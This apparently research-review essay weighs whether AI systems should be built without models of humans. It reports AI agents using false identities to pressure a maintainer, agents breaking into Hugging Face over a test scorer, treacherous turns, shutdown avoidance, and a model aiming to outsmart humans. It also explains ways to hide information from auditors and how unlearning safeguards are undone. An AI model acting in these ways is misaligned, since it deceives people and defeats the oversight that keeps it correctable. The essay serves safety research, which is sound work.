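Two incidents in 2026 differ in how much they seem to have depended on knowledge of people. In one, AI agents used false identities to put pressure on a person who maintains a piece of software, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. This tactic exploits people directly, because a false identity is useful only against someone who cares who is asking.

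In the other incident, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tied the break-in mainly to the agents' interest in how their test's scorer worked. That interest could lead a system to attack a computer without trying to deceive a person.

A system without human models would probably have had little use for false identities, but it might still have searched for the scorer. Neither incident tests this, because both involved models trained on human text.

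### Threats against a system that shares our values

Suppose a system has accurately learned what people care about, and cares about those things too. Kumar and Garrabrant think it could still be dangerous if its security is poor, because anyone who could gain by manipulating it could threaten the things it cares about.

For example, an extortionist tells an AGI that he will poison a city's reservoir unless it gives him control of a power station. The AGI rates the harm from the poisoning at 100 and the harm from losing the power station at 20. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that he would carry out the threat, the expected harm from refusing is 30, so it gives in. A system that cared only about puzzles would ignore him. He could threaten to destroy its puzzles instead, but destroying them would hurt nobody.

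An obvious defence is never to give in. If carrying out the threat would leave the extortionist worse off and he knows that the system always refuses, he has no reason to make the threat. But he has to believe that the system will refuse, and the system has to keep refusing even when people really are about to be hurt, which may be difficult to arrange if it cares about them. If a bug weakened the policy, or an extortionist wrongly thought one had, people could suffer from a threat that nobody would have made against a system with other values.

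Another proposed defence is to give the system a surrogate goal, something extra to care about that doesn't matter to anyone else. If the system minded the destruction of a worthless object as much as the poisoning of a reservoir, an extortionist might threaten the object instead, and carrying out that threat would do no harm. This works only if the extortionist finds the object at least as good a target and the system doesn't neglect its real work to protect the object.

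The threat argument applies to fewer systems than the manipulation argument, because an extortionist has no leverage over a system that can predict what people want but doesn't care whether they get it. Even if a system doesn't have human values, an extortionist can threaten the people who run it. Giving the system human values adds the most risk when it controls things that its operators couldn't hand over themselves, or when it is easier for an extortionist to reach than they are.

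This risk also gets worse as the human model improves. If the system has a poor model of what people value, a threat against the system's values may not threaten much that people care about. So a project that follows the advice to model humans very well, and then builds a system that pursues the modeled values, would need better protection against threats than a project that modeled humans poorly.

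### Minds inside the model

A human model could also do harm while working as its designers intended. Suppose an AI transit planner tests 10,000 possible networks by simulating how each of 100,000 residents would get to work, for a total of a billion simulated commutes. If the simulated residents were detailed enough to feel frustration or pain, the planner would cause suffering on an enormous scale. Its designers couldn't tell this from the output, because they would see only an ordinary map of train lines.

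The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computer "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant argue that modelling humans makes mind crime more likely, because humans matter morally and an accurate model of them might share whatever makes them matter.

But an accurate prediction doesn't always need a detailed simulation. The Boltzmann model used only two numbers to predict how often the commuter would take the tram, and nobody would think such a simple model could suffer. A city can forecast the number of passengers on a line without representing any of them individually. The risk therefore depends more on how the model makes its predictions than on how accurate they are. However, very accurate predictions about one person in unfamiliar situations might require something much closer to a simulated mind.

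It is hard to tell when a model has crossed that line. The behaviorist genie entry on Arbital describes a "nonperson predicate", a test that would certify that a computation is not a person. The test would have to cover everything the AI might consider, resist loopholes, and still approve enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work. The alternative is to permit only human models that are clearly too simple to be conscious. This would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human, including when it models something humans have partly influenced, such as most things in a city.

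No accepted test of this kind exists, because people don't agree on what makes a computation conscious. Leaving out human models wouldn't completely remove the problem, because an AI's own internal processes might also matter morally. The Arbital entry lists this as a separate danger.

### Agents inside a predictor

A system built to predict people could also end up containing an agent with its own aims. Training searches a huge range of possible programs for one that predicts well. People often choose actions by thinking about the consequences, and one way to predict them is to do the same thinking, so the search may find a program that plans.

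A system that learns to predict a chess grandmaster's moves could memorise common positions, but it will do better in new positions if it can work out which moves are good. The part that does this is a small planner, whose goals are limited to the game. The fear is that a much more capable predictor might contain a planner with goals beyond its prediction task, and that this planner would make accurate predictions only for as long as doing so served those goals.

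Kumar and Garrabrant think a system designed to predict human preferences is strictly more likely to have this problem, but only slightly. They don't explain why the difference should be small, though one reason is that many difficult tasks reward planning whether or not they involve people. A program that learns Go by playing against itself has to look ahead, and so might a system that designs factories. Avoiding human models would remove only one of the reasons for training to produce planners, so this argument adds little to the case against human models.

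### A deeper fault

Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection to keeping a system ignorant of people. In a comment on Arbital's entry about behaviorist genies, he wrote that the restriction didn't seem to make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine a system that designers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He called such a failure "a super scary bug" and thought it would be a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble one way or another.

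This is a strong objection to the idea that keeping a system ignorant fixes what is wrong with it. If GPT-2 had known nothing about offensive text, the reversed sign would still have been in the code. A system that would manipulate people as soon as it understood them already has the wrong aims, and those aims could lead it to misbehave in other ways, such as using only its knowledge of computers to try to avoid being switched off.

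But Kumar and Garrabrant's argument assumes that the first AGI may have faults its designers don't know about. Keeping the AGI ignorant of humans could then reduce the damage from those faults without fixing them. Similarly, building a nuclear reactor far from any city doesn't make a meltdown less likely, but fewer people will be hurt if one happens. Christiano's objection matters less if designers use ignorance as an extra precaution and keep looking for faults.

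It matters much more if the designers take good behaviour as evidence that the system is safe. Suppose a system has never learned about people and passes every test for manipulation. It may have good aims, or it may just not know how to manipulate anyone, and the designers can't tell which from the tests. If the system later picks up that knowledge from its work, they will find out only after they have come to trust it.

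## Whether knowledge of people can be kept out

A system's ignorance of people protects its designers only while it lasts, so those who decide against human models must keep the system from learning about people both during training and once it is in use. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is the most detailed account of what this would take.

### The behaviorist genie's two designs

The Arbital entry lists five aims for the design. The AI shouldn't create minds that can suffer, whether in its models of people or in its own processes. It shouldn't model alien civilisations or distant superintelligences. It shouldn't be able to manipulate its programmers, and self-improvement should be harder for it. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI restricted this way could still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

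These aims overlap, but meeting one doesn't guarantee another. An AI might learn from a simple table that a programmer approves anything sent to her after 6 p.m. Nobody would worry that the table could suffer, but the AI could use this information to manipulate her.

In the first of two possible designs, the AI detects when a modelling problem starts to involve modelling minds, and switches to a permitted kind of model. For example, a transit planner that needs to know how many people will use a station at eight in the morning would look this up in a table of travel habits instead of simulating the residents. The design requires the AI to detect every such case. It might allow a richer model of some of the programmers' intentions, as long as the model wasn't good enough for the AI to manipulate them.

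If the AI can rewrite its own code, the restriction also has to survive the rewriting. It might not, because the restriction makes some of the AI's predictions worse, and an AI looking for ways to predict better could find that removing the restriction helps.

The second design is an AI that runs a known algorithm, can't improve itself and has only abilities that its designers have carefully chosen. People monitor it and must approve each new subject before the AI models it. If they never approve the subject of manipulating programmers, that might be most of what is needed to keep this knowledge out, provided the AI never models a subject without approval.

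Yudkowsky saw that this would take a lot of vigilance, particularly if the AI tried to open a new human-modelling subject every second. That would be 86,400 requests a day. If each took five minutes to review, the project would need 900 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

The second design also doesn't fit today's leading systems, because their developers know the training procedure but mostly don't know what algorithm the trained network runs. They would need the first design's alarm, and would have to add it to a network that nobody fully understands.

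### How people leak into the work

*Thoughts on Human Models* notes that puzzles reveal something about the people who set them, especially if someone has adapted them to represent a more human problem. Engineering exercises also contain information about people. If a lift for eight passengers has to carry 630 kilograms, the passengers weigh about 79 kilograms each, and the height of a handrail shows roughly where their hands are.

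Designers may also leave traces of human thinking in a system without noticing. A reader of the 2019 post argued that people are very bad at telling facts about the world from facts about how they understand it. A programmer who builds a simulated world might sort its objects into tools and obstacles without realising that this division reflects what people do with them. The reader thought designers were more likely to overlook such traces than to remove them all, and preferred that they build systems able to cope with human influence.

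Places where people live contain more information, because people have arranged them. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, treated this as an opportunity. A robot that arrives in someone's home could learn what she wants from the state of the rooms before she has said anything. The method considers each possible set of preferences $\theta$ and asks how likely a person with those preferences would be to leave the home in its present state $s$:

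$$P(s \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

Suppose a vase stands in a narrow corridor, and the robot starts with a 50% probability that the owner cares about it. Suppose also that an owner who didn't care would knock it over on 2% of her walks past, and one who cared never would. With an owner who didn't care, the vase would survive 100 walks about 13% of the time, so finding it intact after 100 walks raises the probability that she cares to about 88%. After 200 walks, the probability would be about 98%.

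The calculation uses a human model, because the robot needs an assumption about how a person with given preferences behaves. Shah and colleagues deliberately supplied a version of the Boltzmann model. Without such an assumption, a system could not infer a person's preferences from the vase. But if it were rewarded in training for predicting where objects will be tomorrow, the training would favor learning a similar assumption even if nobody intended it, and that would be an implicit human model.

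Feedback can also give a system knowledge of people. In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah guessed that feedback on a system's reasoning, rather than its results, might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made the number up. For a sales system he put the increase at about 1%. When a participant pointed out that people would leave traces even in demonstrations of how to solve equations, Garrabrant agreed that this was a worry in the limit, but he thought a system might do something great before the traces mattered.

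A complete ban on information about people is unworkable, since even the weight of a lift passenger would break it. For most leaks, a more reasonable test seems to be whether together they give a system something it could use to deceive or manipulate people. The height of a handrail falls far short of that. The procedurally generated worlds that Kumar and Garrabrant recommended would keep out much of the information more useful for manipulation, such as records of what people say to each other.

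### Hiding facts on purpose

In 2021 Christiano considered hiding information about people, or details of the training process, from an AI so that it couldn't easily answer questions by predicting what a person would say. But he expected some information to get through, because things people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. This helps an AI predict people's answers but may not help it answer honestly, so even a partial leak could push training towards prediction. Christiano thought a moderate leak might be harmless, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

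Hiding facts also fails to prevent the same behaviour because an AI could learn how people see the world from the training answers. If people label thousands of camera images according to whether the diamond is still there, their labels show what they notice and what they miss. Designers can't hide this information, because they are training the AI on it.

Christiano objected more broadly that the approach resembles "security through obscurity", the engineers' term for protection that fails once somebody learns how it works. The designers would have to hide a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. A good cipher stays secure even when its method is public, and a defender who faces a stronger attacker can use a longer key, with each extra bit doubling the number of keys to try. Facts about human psychology, by contrast, don't become harder to infer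 as the AI improves.

He still thought that hiding information defeated some of his own arguments for why honest answers are hard to get, and that he might return to the idea if everything else failed. His worry applies most to a system whose training rewards it for finding the hidden facts, as training on human answers does. A system that designs transistors and is scored by a physics simulator gains nothing from working out what people are like, at least until it has some other reason to do so.

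### Filtering and unlearning

The best experiments on keeping knowledge out of language models concern dangerous biology and medicine. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to release models that nobody could easily turn into advisers on biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents on related biology. Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the main training set's documents.

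The filtered models did far worse on the removed topics than a model trained on everything, and about as well on other subjects. They still substantially resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

Those earlier safeguards included unlearning methods, which try to suppress knowledge a network already has. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a network's internal processing of unwanted text. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the network further on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to the suppressed subject.

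They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information by adding documents in which another model had rewritten the biology incorrectly. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone. Further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because the models became more familiar with the vocabulary. A designer who trained a system on false information about people could run into the same problem.

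A filter can also remove single words or phrases and keep the rest of the document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to remove medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, but their results outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

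Rathi and Radford compared removing medical words from the training data with a leading unlearning method. To bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after filtering as after unlearning. The gap grew with the size of the model. This supports training a new network if a team changes its mind about human models.

### Why people are harder to filter out than medicine

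None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of people. Medicine is a large subject, but a classifier can mark most of the words that belong to it. Information about people is spread across novels, court records, product reviews and code comments, and even a physics textbook shows which mistakes its author expects readers to make.

A language model can also learn from very little. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short scraps of it in some of its English training documents. Suppose that half of a 500-billion-token training set reveals something about people, and that a filter catches 99% of that half. About 2.5 billion tokens would get through, roughly eight times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to try to teach their models the biology that had been removed. The comparison is rough because the leftover tokens would be thinly spread, but it shows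 that the filter would have to be very good.

There seems to be no published attempt to keep knowledge of people out of a large model. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) comes closest. It suggests training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" to find out how the words affect theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly calls for training on data without the standard format of one psychological test. Either experiment would remove much less from the training data than a behaviorist genie requires.

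Other researchers are working in the opposite direction. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes a way to train models on simulated conversations so that they keep better track of what a user is thinking. Commercial developers have much more reason to pay for this than for a model with a poor understanding of its users.

### Working out what was removed

Even a perfect filter removes only what is explicit in the data, and a model may be able to infer the missing information from what remains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by training GPT-3.5 further on only distances and directions between known cities and places with invented names such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, and no single document gave its location. One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two possibilities,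 and a third can identify the right one.

The trained model identified City 50337 as Paris, and named a food that people eat there, more often than chance would explain. In similar experiments, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or found the rule behind pairs of numbers. They did this without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 mostly failed the city task when it saw up to 200 of the same documents in a prompt, which suggests that the trained model had made the inference during training. An overseer who read everything the model wrote could therefore not have seen it happen.

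GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so this ability may grow as models improve, but it was unreliable for complicated patterns. The models had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. Picking one city out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, and a model of what persuades people would take far more. A system trained only on physics would also have no knowledge of people to connect the hints to. The experiment is therefore a serious warning for developers who filter human text, but a weaker one for those who never used any.

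*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses related findings that models can describe the behaviour they are being trained to show, even when no training example describes it. They can also learn which sources in their training data are reliable, and absorb more from those. A system could in principle learn about its trainers in a similar way, from patterns in what they reward.

Information can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too, an effect they called subliminal learning. Filtering out mentions of cats would not have prevented this, because the numbers contained none.

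It is unclear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it when both models had started out as the same network, so it is mainly a danger for a team that trains its system on the output of a closely related model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of training a network further by adjusting a small set of added numbers. But the paper concentrates on models whose internal workings are public, while Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't say how it trains those further. A team that wants no human models should in any case be careful with synthetic data, because a program that writes "abstract" puzzles may itself have learned from human text.

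### What can be seen inside a model

Designers who can't be sure of keeping knowledge of people out of a system would want to be able to detect it, and some of it is surprisingly easy to find. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues studied a chat version of the language model Llama 2 with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class. When the researchers altered these estimates inside the network, its answers changed to match.

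Other researchers have looked for theory of mind in models. A common test is a story in which Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, Ben moves them while she is out, and the reader has to say where Anna will look. In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues decoded from a model's internal activity whether a character's belief was true or false. Altering that activity changed the model's performance on such tests.

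Researchers who find an ability in a network may not be able to remove it cleanly. In 2025 Yuheng Wu and colleagues identified the parameters that mattered most for theory of mind in language models. Altering as little as 0.001% of them made the models much worse at theory-of-mind tests, but also damaged their general understanding of language. This fits the results on unlearning, and suggests that in a network trained on text, knowledge of people is mixed up with much of what makes the network useful.

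Two studies from 2026 tracked this ability during the training of OLMo 2, a family of language models. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* reports that performance on stories with a false belief rose above chance only after 12.5% of the pretraining data. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* found that larger models did better only if they had also seen a lot of text, and that only the two larger versions of OLMo 2 it tested were still improving late in the main stage of training. A developer could therefore test a network at intervals and stop training when the ability appeared, but the network would then miss whatever else it would have learned from the remaining text.

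However, such tests are weak detectors of whether a system models humans. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that ordinary training on examples was enough for competitive scores on current benchmarks, so a system may pass by exploiting patterns in the stories without simulating anyone's mind. Failing is also weak evidence that a system lacks knowledge of people, since it might misread the story and still know which arguments people find convincing. For designers who want no human model, wrongly concluding that a system lacks this knowledge is more dangerous than wrongly concluding that it has it.

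Probes can mislead too. Rathi and Radford trained probes to pick out medical words from the internal activity of their filtered models. These did nearly as well as a probe on an unfiltered model, even though the filtered models had almost no medical knowledge. A probe's success at detecting medical words therefore does not show that the model understands them.

This could help a behaviorist genie, because its alarm has to recognise a forbidden subject without the system having mastered it. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained without medical words was easier to teach to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. They think it had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, the alarm would be fairly crude. The filtered models' activity poorly predicted whether a text was about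 neurology or infectious disease, and a physics system might similarly be unable to tell a person from a new kind of crystal.

### Why nobody can simply measure it

A single number for how much a system knows about people would be more useful than a collection of probes. Mutual information is hard to use for this, though it seems the natural choice, because calculating it requires probabilities, which come from things that vary. While an official's verdicts vary from plan to plan, there is only one human species to compare a system with. As Christiano pointed out, nobody can rerun the whole training process in worlds where humans are different to see whether the system changes too.

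He considered using an adversary instead. A second network tries to extract facts about people from the first network's internal activity, and the first network is trained until the second one fails. The adversary must not already contain those facts, or its correct answers wouldn't be evidence that the first network contains them. Designers could give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn the facts, but then the first network might easily store a lot of information about people in a form that such a weak adversary couldn't extract.

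A system can hide information in this way with only two digits. Suppose it stores an official's verdict as a pair. The first digit is a random 0 or 1, and the second matches the first if she will approve and differs if she won't. Either digit alone has zero mutual information with her verdict, but together they determine it completely. The same method works with 100 digits, any 99 of which give no information about the verdict. An auditor can't check every combination of numbers in a network that has billions of them. There is no evidence that training produces anything like this, but because it is possible, a low reading on a practical test can't prove that a system is ignorant.

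Showing that a system knows a lot is also difficult. In 2018 David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that, without assumptions about the data, the mutual information anyone can reliably demonstrate grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so doubling the samples adds a bit or two.

One participant in Garrabrant's conversation with Shah objected that mutual information would count far too much, since a physics system and a person both carry information about gravity. The participant suggested counting only what remains once physics and other background facts are known:

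$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$$

Here $X$ would be the facts about people, $Y$ the system and $Z$ the background. Garrabrant answered that the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which he said nobody had invented yet.

The word "logical" refers to a gap in ordinary information theory, which doesn't measure what a system has computed. The trillionth digit of π is fixed by mathematics, so by the usual definition it has no uncertainty, and its mutual information with any computer is zero. Yet one computer may have calculated it while another hasn't. Similarly, a complete enough description of the physical world might determine how people behave. Then $H(X \mid Z)$ would be zero, and every system would score zero under the formula, including one that understood people perfectly. Overseers need to know what a system has worked out, and there is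 no accepted way to measure that.

### Learning about people later

Designers might still succeed in training a capable system that knows almost nothing about people. Shah thought this ignorance would make a system somewhat smarter than humans less risky, because it couldn't plan a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can safely stop. He was much more frightened of using the same approach for a system vastly smarter than humans.

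If a system without human models had goals, it would probably seek more resources. That would give it a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and it could do so very quickly and then act against them. Shah said that with iterated amplification, designers could at least hope to have made the system try to help before it became so powerful. Garrabrant agreed that avoiding human models postponed part of the problem, and said he didn't want anyone to rely on systems without them forever.

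O'Brien and colleagues found that missing knowledge can be easy to replace. Their filtered models answered questions about the removed biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence they tested stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage. Their models could already read English and knew ordinary biology, so a system trained on physics simulations would have more to learn before it could use such a passage.

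Containment can slow a system's learning about people, for example by keeping it off the internet. But a system in use has to receive tasks and deliver results. If engineers send back 38 of its 40 transistor designs with requests for changes, it learns something about the engineers, and it will learn more every week that they use it.

Hubinger pointed out another way the restriction could fail when he proposed STEM AI. A model that reasons only about what is inside its sandbox could still build other models that reason about what is outside. Suppose engineers ask a chip-design system for a faster way to find faults, and it writes a program that learns from experience. If they install the program on the company's network, where it can read their email, it could learn about people even though the chip-design system never reasoned about them.

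Hubinger saw two possible remedies. Designers could keep the model from containing any process that searches for ways to achieve an objective, or they could ensure that every such process was myopic, meaning that it optimized only for its immediate step and so had no incentive to build something whose benefit would come later. He hoped that either would be easier to enforce in a model that didn't reason about people. But he noted that extending a safety guarantee to whatever a model builds is a problem for every approach of this kind, and he thought it was particularly bad for this one.

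Yudkowsky's entry connects the same danger to a broader effort to stop an AI from modifying itself or creating other agents. A strict rule against writing programs that learn would prevent that danger, but it would also rule out much ordinary engineering, because engineers now use such programs to find faults, predict how materials will behave and control machines.

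## What a system without human models could do

Hubinger's STEM AI is the most concrete proposal for a system without human models. It would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its designers would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internal workings) to check that it never modeled anything outside its sandbox.

### Hubinger's four tests

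Hubinger applied the same four tests to STEM AI and ten other proposals. The tests for outer and inner alignment concern safety. Training competitiveness is about whether a team could practically build the system, and performance competitiveness is about whether anyone would want it.

A proposal is outer aligned if people would be happy with a system that really pursued its training objective. STEM AI probably isn't outer aligned, because a system whose goal was to solve as many differential equations as possible would try to get more computers and avoid being switched off.

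Work on inner alignment usually aims to make sure that a system pursues its training objective and not something else. The aim for STEM AI is slightly different, because a system that pursued its training objective without limit would be dangerous. Designers want a model that solves the problems it is given and has no goals outside the sandbox. Hubinger thought that leaving out human models might help, since a system that models agents such as people may be more likely to become an agent itself.

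Garrabrant pointed out that avoiding human models also carries a safety risk. A system that can't learn from people how to reason has to discover it on its own, perhaps through a long search that resembles evolution. People may find the resulting reasoning alien and hard to inspect. They also can't correct it step by step without teaching the system about themselves. He thought this risk and the risk of manipulation were too different to compare directly, and he wasn't sure which was larger.

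A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. In 2020 Hubinger left open whether this method met that standard, because the answer depended on how well machine learning would do in science and mathematics compared with other fields.

Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do what people want from an AGI. A STEM AI could design a drug but couldn't explain the side effects to a frightened patient. Hubinger thought the restriction could greatly reduce the system's usefulness, but also that advances in areas like protein folding or nanotechnology might be more valuable than anything other kinds of advanced AI could offer. A project that mainly wanted help aligning its next system would get almost nothing from a STEM AI.

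### How much human information real systems have used

Several existing systems do part of what STEM AI would do, with very different amounts of information from people.

| System | Tasks | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go | The rules |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | Geometry proofs | Rules of deduction |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicting protein shapes | About 170,000 measured structures |
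| AlphaProof (2024) | Formal proofs in much of mathematics | Code, mathematical writing, proofs and about a million problems |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | Programming and mathematics | A language model that had already learned from human text |

The first four come from Google DeepMind. While developing AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, its researchers trained one network on expert players' moves and another purely by self-play. The self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at winning, so knowledge of people turned out to be unnecessary, at least in Go.

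AlphaGeometry took a similar approach to mathematics. Its language model learned from 100 million examples that a program generated, without any human demonstrations, and the system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. AlphaFold's data came from human laboratories but are mostly about proteins. Shah cited AlphaFold as proof that AI can do superhuman scientific work without human models. He would still have bet against training good scientific reasoning in general this way, because learning it from people seemed much easier.

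AlphaProof needed more human input. It first learned from code and mathematical text, then from proofs people had written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Another model turned about a million human-written problems into roughly 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Lean could check whether a proof was correct, but it could not identify which statements were worth trying to prove.

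One participant in Garrabrant and Shah's conversation observed that such methods suit problems that a computer could solve by brute force given unlimited time. It could in principle list every possible proof of a given theorem and check each one, or play out every game of Go. But it couldn't find an interesting theorem this way unless someone had already defined "interesting".

Human examples also make the search much shorter. If a proof has 20 steps with 100 possible moves at each, a system has $10^{40}$ sequences to try. If human proofs narrow the choice to three plausible moves per step, about 3.5 billion remain. A system can learn to narrow the choice by itself, as AlphaZero did, but AlphaZero could learn from who won each game of Go, whereas a long failed proof may give no clue about which step went wrong.

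The name "Absolute Zero" is a little misleading. Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model invent programming tasks and solve them, while a program checked the results. In each task, the model was given two of three things (a program, its input and its output) and had to work out the third. For inventing a task, it received a reward of $1-s$, where $s$ was the fraction of its attempts that succeeded, or nothing if they all failed. This rewarded tasks that were hard but possible.

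Their best model did slightly better overall on coding and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. But it had started as a language model trained on human text. A version of Llama trained with the same method wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to outsmart "less intelligent humans". This was not part of any task it was given, so the idea presumably came from its earlier training text.

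In these five cases, the systems that cover more subjects generally used more human information. Five examples are too few to establish a rule, but there seems to be no public example of a system that reasons well across science and mathematics without having learned from human writing.

### Where the strongest results come from

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98% on Tier 4.

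Astra is about as far from STEM AI as a system can be. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including general web pages, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The training data also include people's conversations with ChatGPT and examples of office work that OpenAI paid experienced professionals to create. OpenAI filters the data to reduce personal information, but a forum post with someone's address removed still shows how people argue.

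Some of the text used to train GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's earlier models. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra is also the company's first model for which other models did a significant part of the supervision. This may mean fewer human ratings, but models that learned from human text can still pass on information about people when they supervise another model.

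The summary gives only broad ranges for the amount of data and doesn't break the text down by subject. OpenAI's safety documentation confirms that the company used reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's mathematical ability came from automatically checked practice and how much from human writing.

Even less is public about the model behind OpenAI's next big mathematical release. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, which it said included solutions to hundreds of open questions. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The International Business Times article *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI disclosed neither the model's name nor the prompts, so outsiders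 can't match the model to a public training summary.

The results are still provisional. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims that a single agent solved problems from a single prompt as unverified until others could replicate them.

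AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry, working in formal languages, together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 on that year's problems with proofs in ordinary language. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, reported that OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for the olympiad. The model probably began with human text, since OpenAI has trained models that way for some time.

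The leading general systems start from human text, which counts against STEM AI's training competitiveness. A team that gave up human text would have to find another starting point while its rivals kept improving theirs. The evidence doesn't prove that human text is necessary, because no one seems to have spent comparable resources on a general system without it. Go programs also relied on human games until researchers found that the programs could learn without them.

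The results may be worse for performance competitiveness. Hubinger hoped that scientific advances would make up for everything a STEM AI couldn't do. But if general systems trained on human text can supply the same advances and also answer email, customers have little commercial reason to choose the restricted system. Its main selling point would be safety, which benefits many people besides the customer.

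### Working with people without data about them

Even a pure engineering system has to hand its work to people, and some systems would have to work alongside them. Researchers have studied whether working alongside people requires human data, using a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together in a shared kitchen.

In 2019 Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues found that programs trained by self-play in a cooperative cooking game did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. Such programs can rely on habits that only their copies share. If both cooks always walk clockwise, for example, neither learns what to do when a partner comes the other way. Programs trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, did better with real people.

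Two years later, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind got better results without any human data. They trained many self-play programs separately so that each played differently, and saved copies from earlier in training to serve as less skilled partners. They then trained a new program to cooperate with all of them. With human partners, it scored higher than programs trained by ordinary self-play or with a model of human play, and the participants preferred it.

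In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues trained a program with only one partner but across a huge number of computer-generated kitchen layouts, and it still worked well with people. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's interest in procedurally generated worlds.

These programs had never seen a human play, but had learned to deal with partners whose behaviour they couldn't fully predict. If reasoning about agents in general is dangerous, as Garrabrant feared, leaving out human data removes only part of the danger.

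Cooperation is also unusually easy in this game, because both players want the same soup and each can see what the other is doing. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program from scratch to play Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances among seven players, and found that its strategy was incompatible with those of programs based on human play. A later program that combined self-play with a model of human moves came first in a tournament with 62 people. When a group could settle on many different conventions, as with alliances or language, a newcomer needs to learn which ones people use.

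### Scientist AI

Some designers keep the human data but change what the system learns to do with it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of imitating people or trying to please them. They worry about imitation because people have goals, including self-preservation, and sometimes lie to achieve them. A system that learns to continue human text may learn to do the same.

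*The Case for Scientist AI*, written by LawZero, which is developing the idea, describes the central component as a predictor that takes a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day, and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate facts from communication. A verified temperature reading goes in as a fact, but most human writing goes in only as a record that a particular person made a particular claim.

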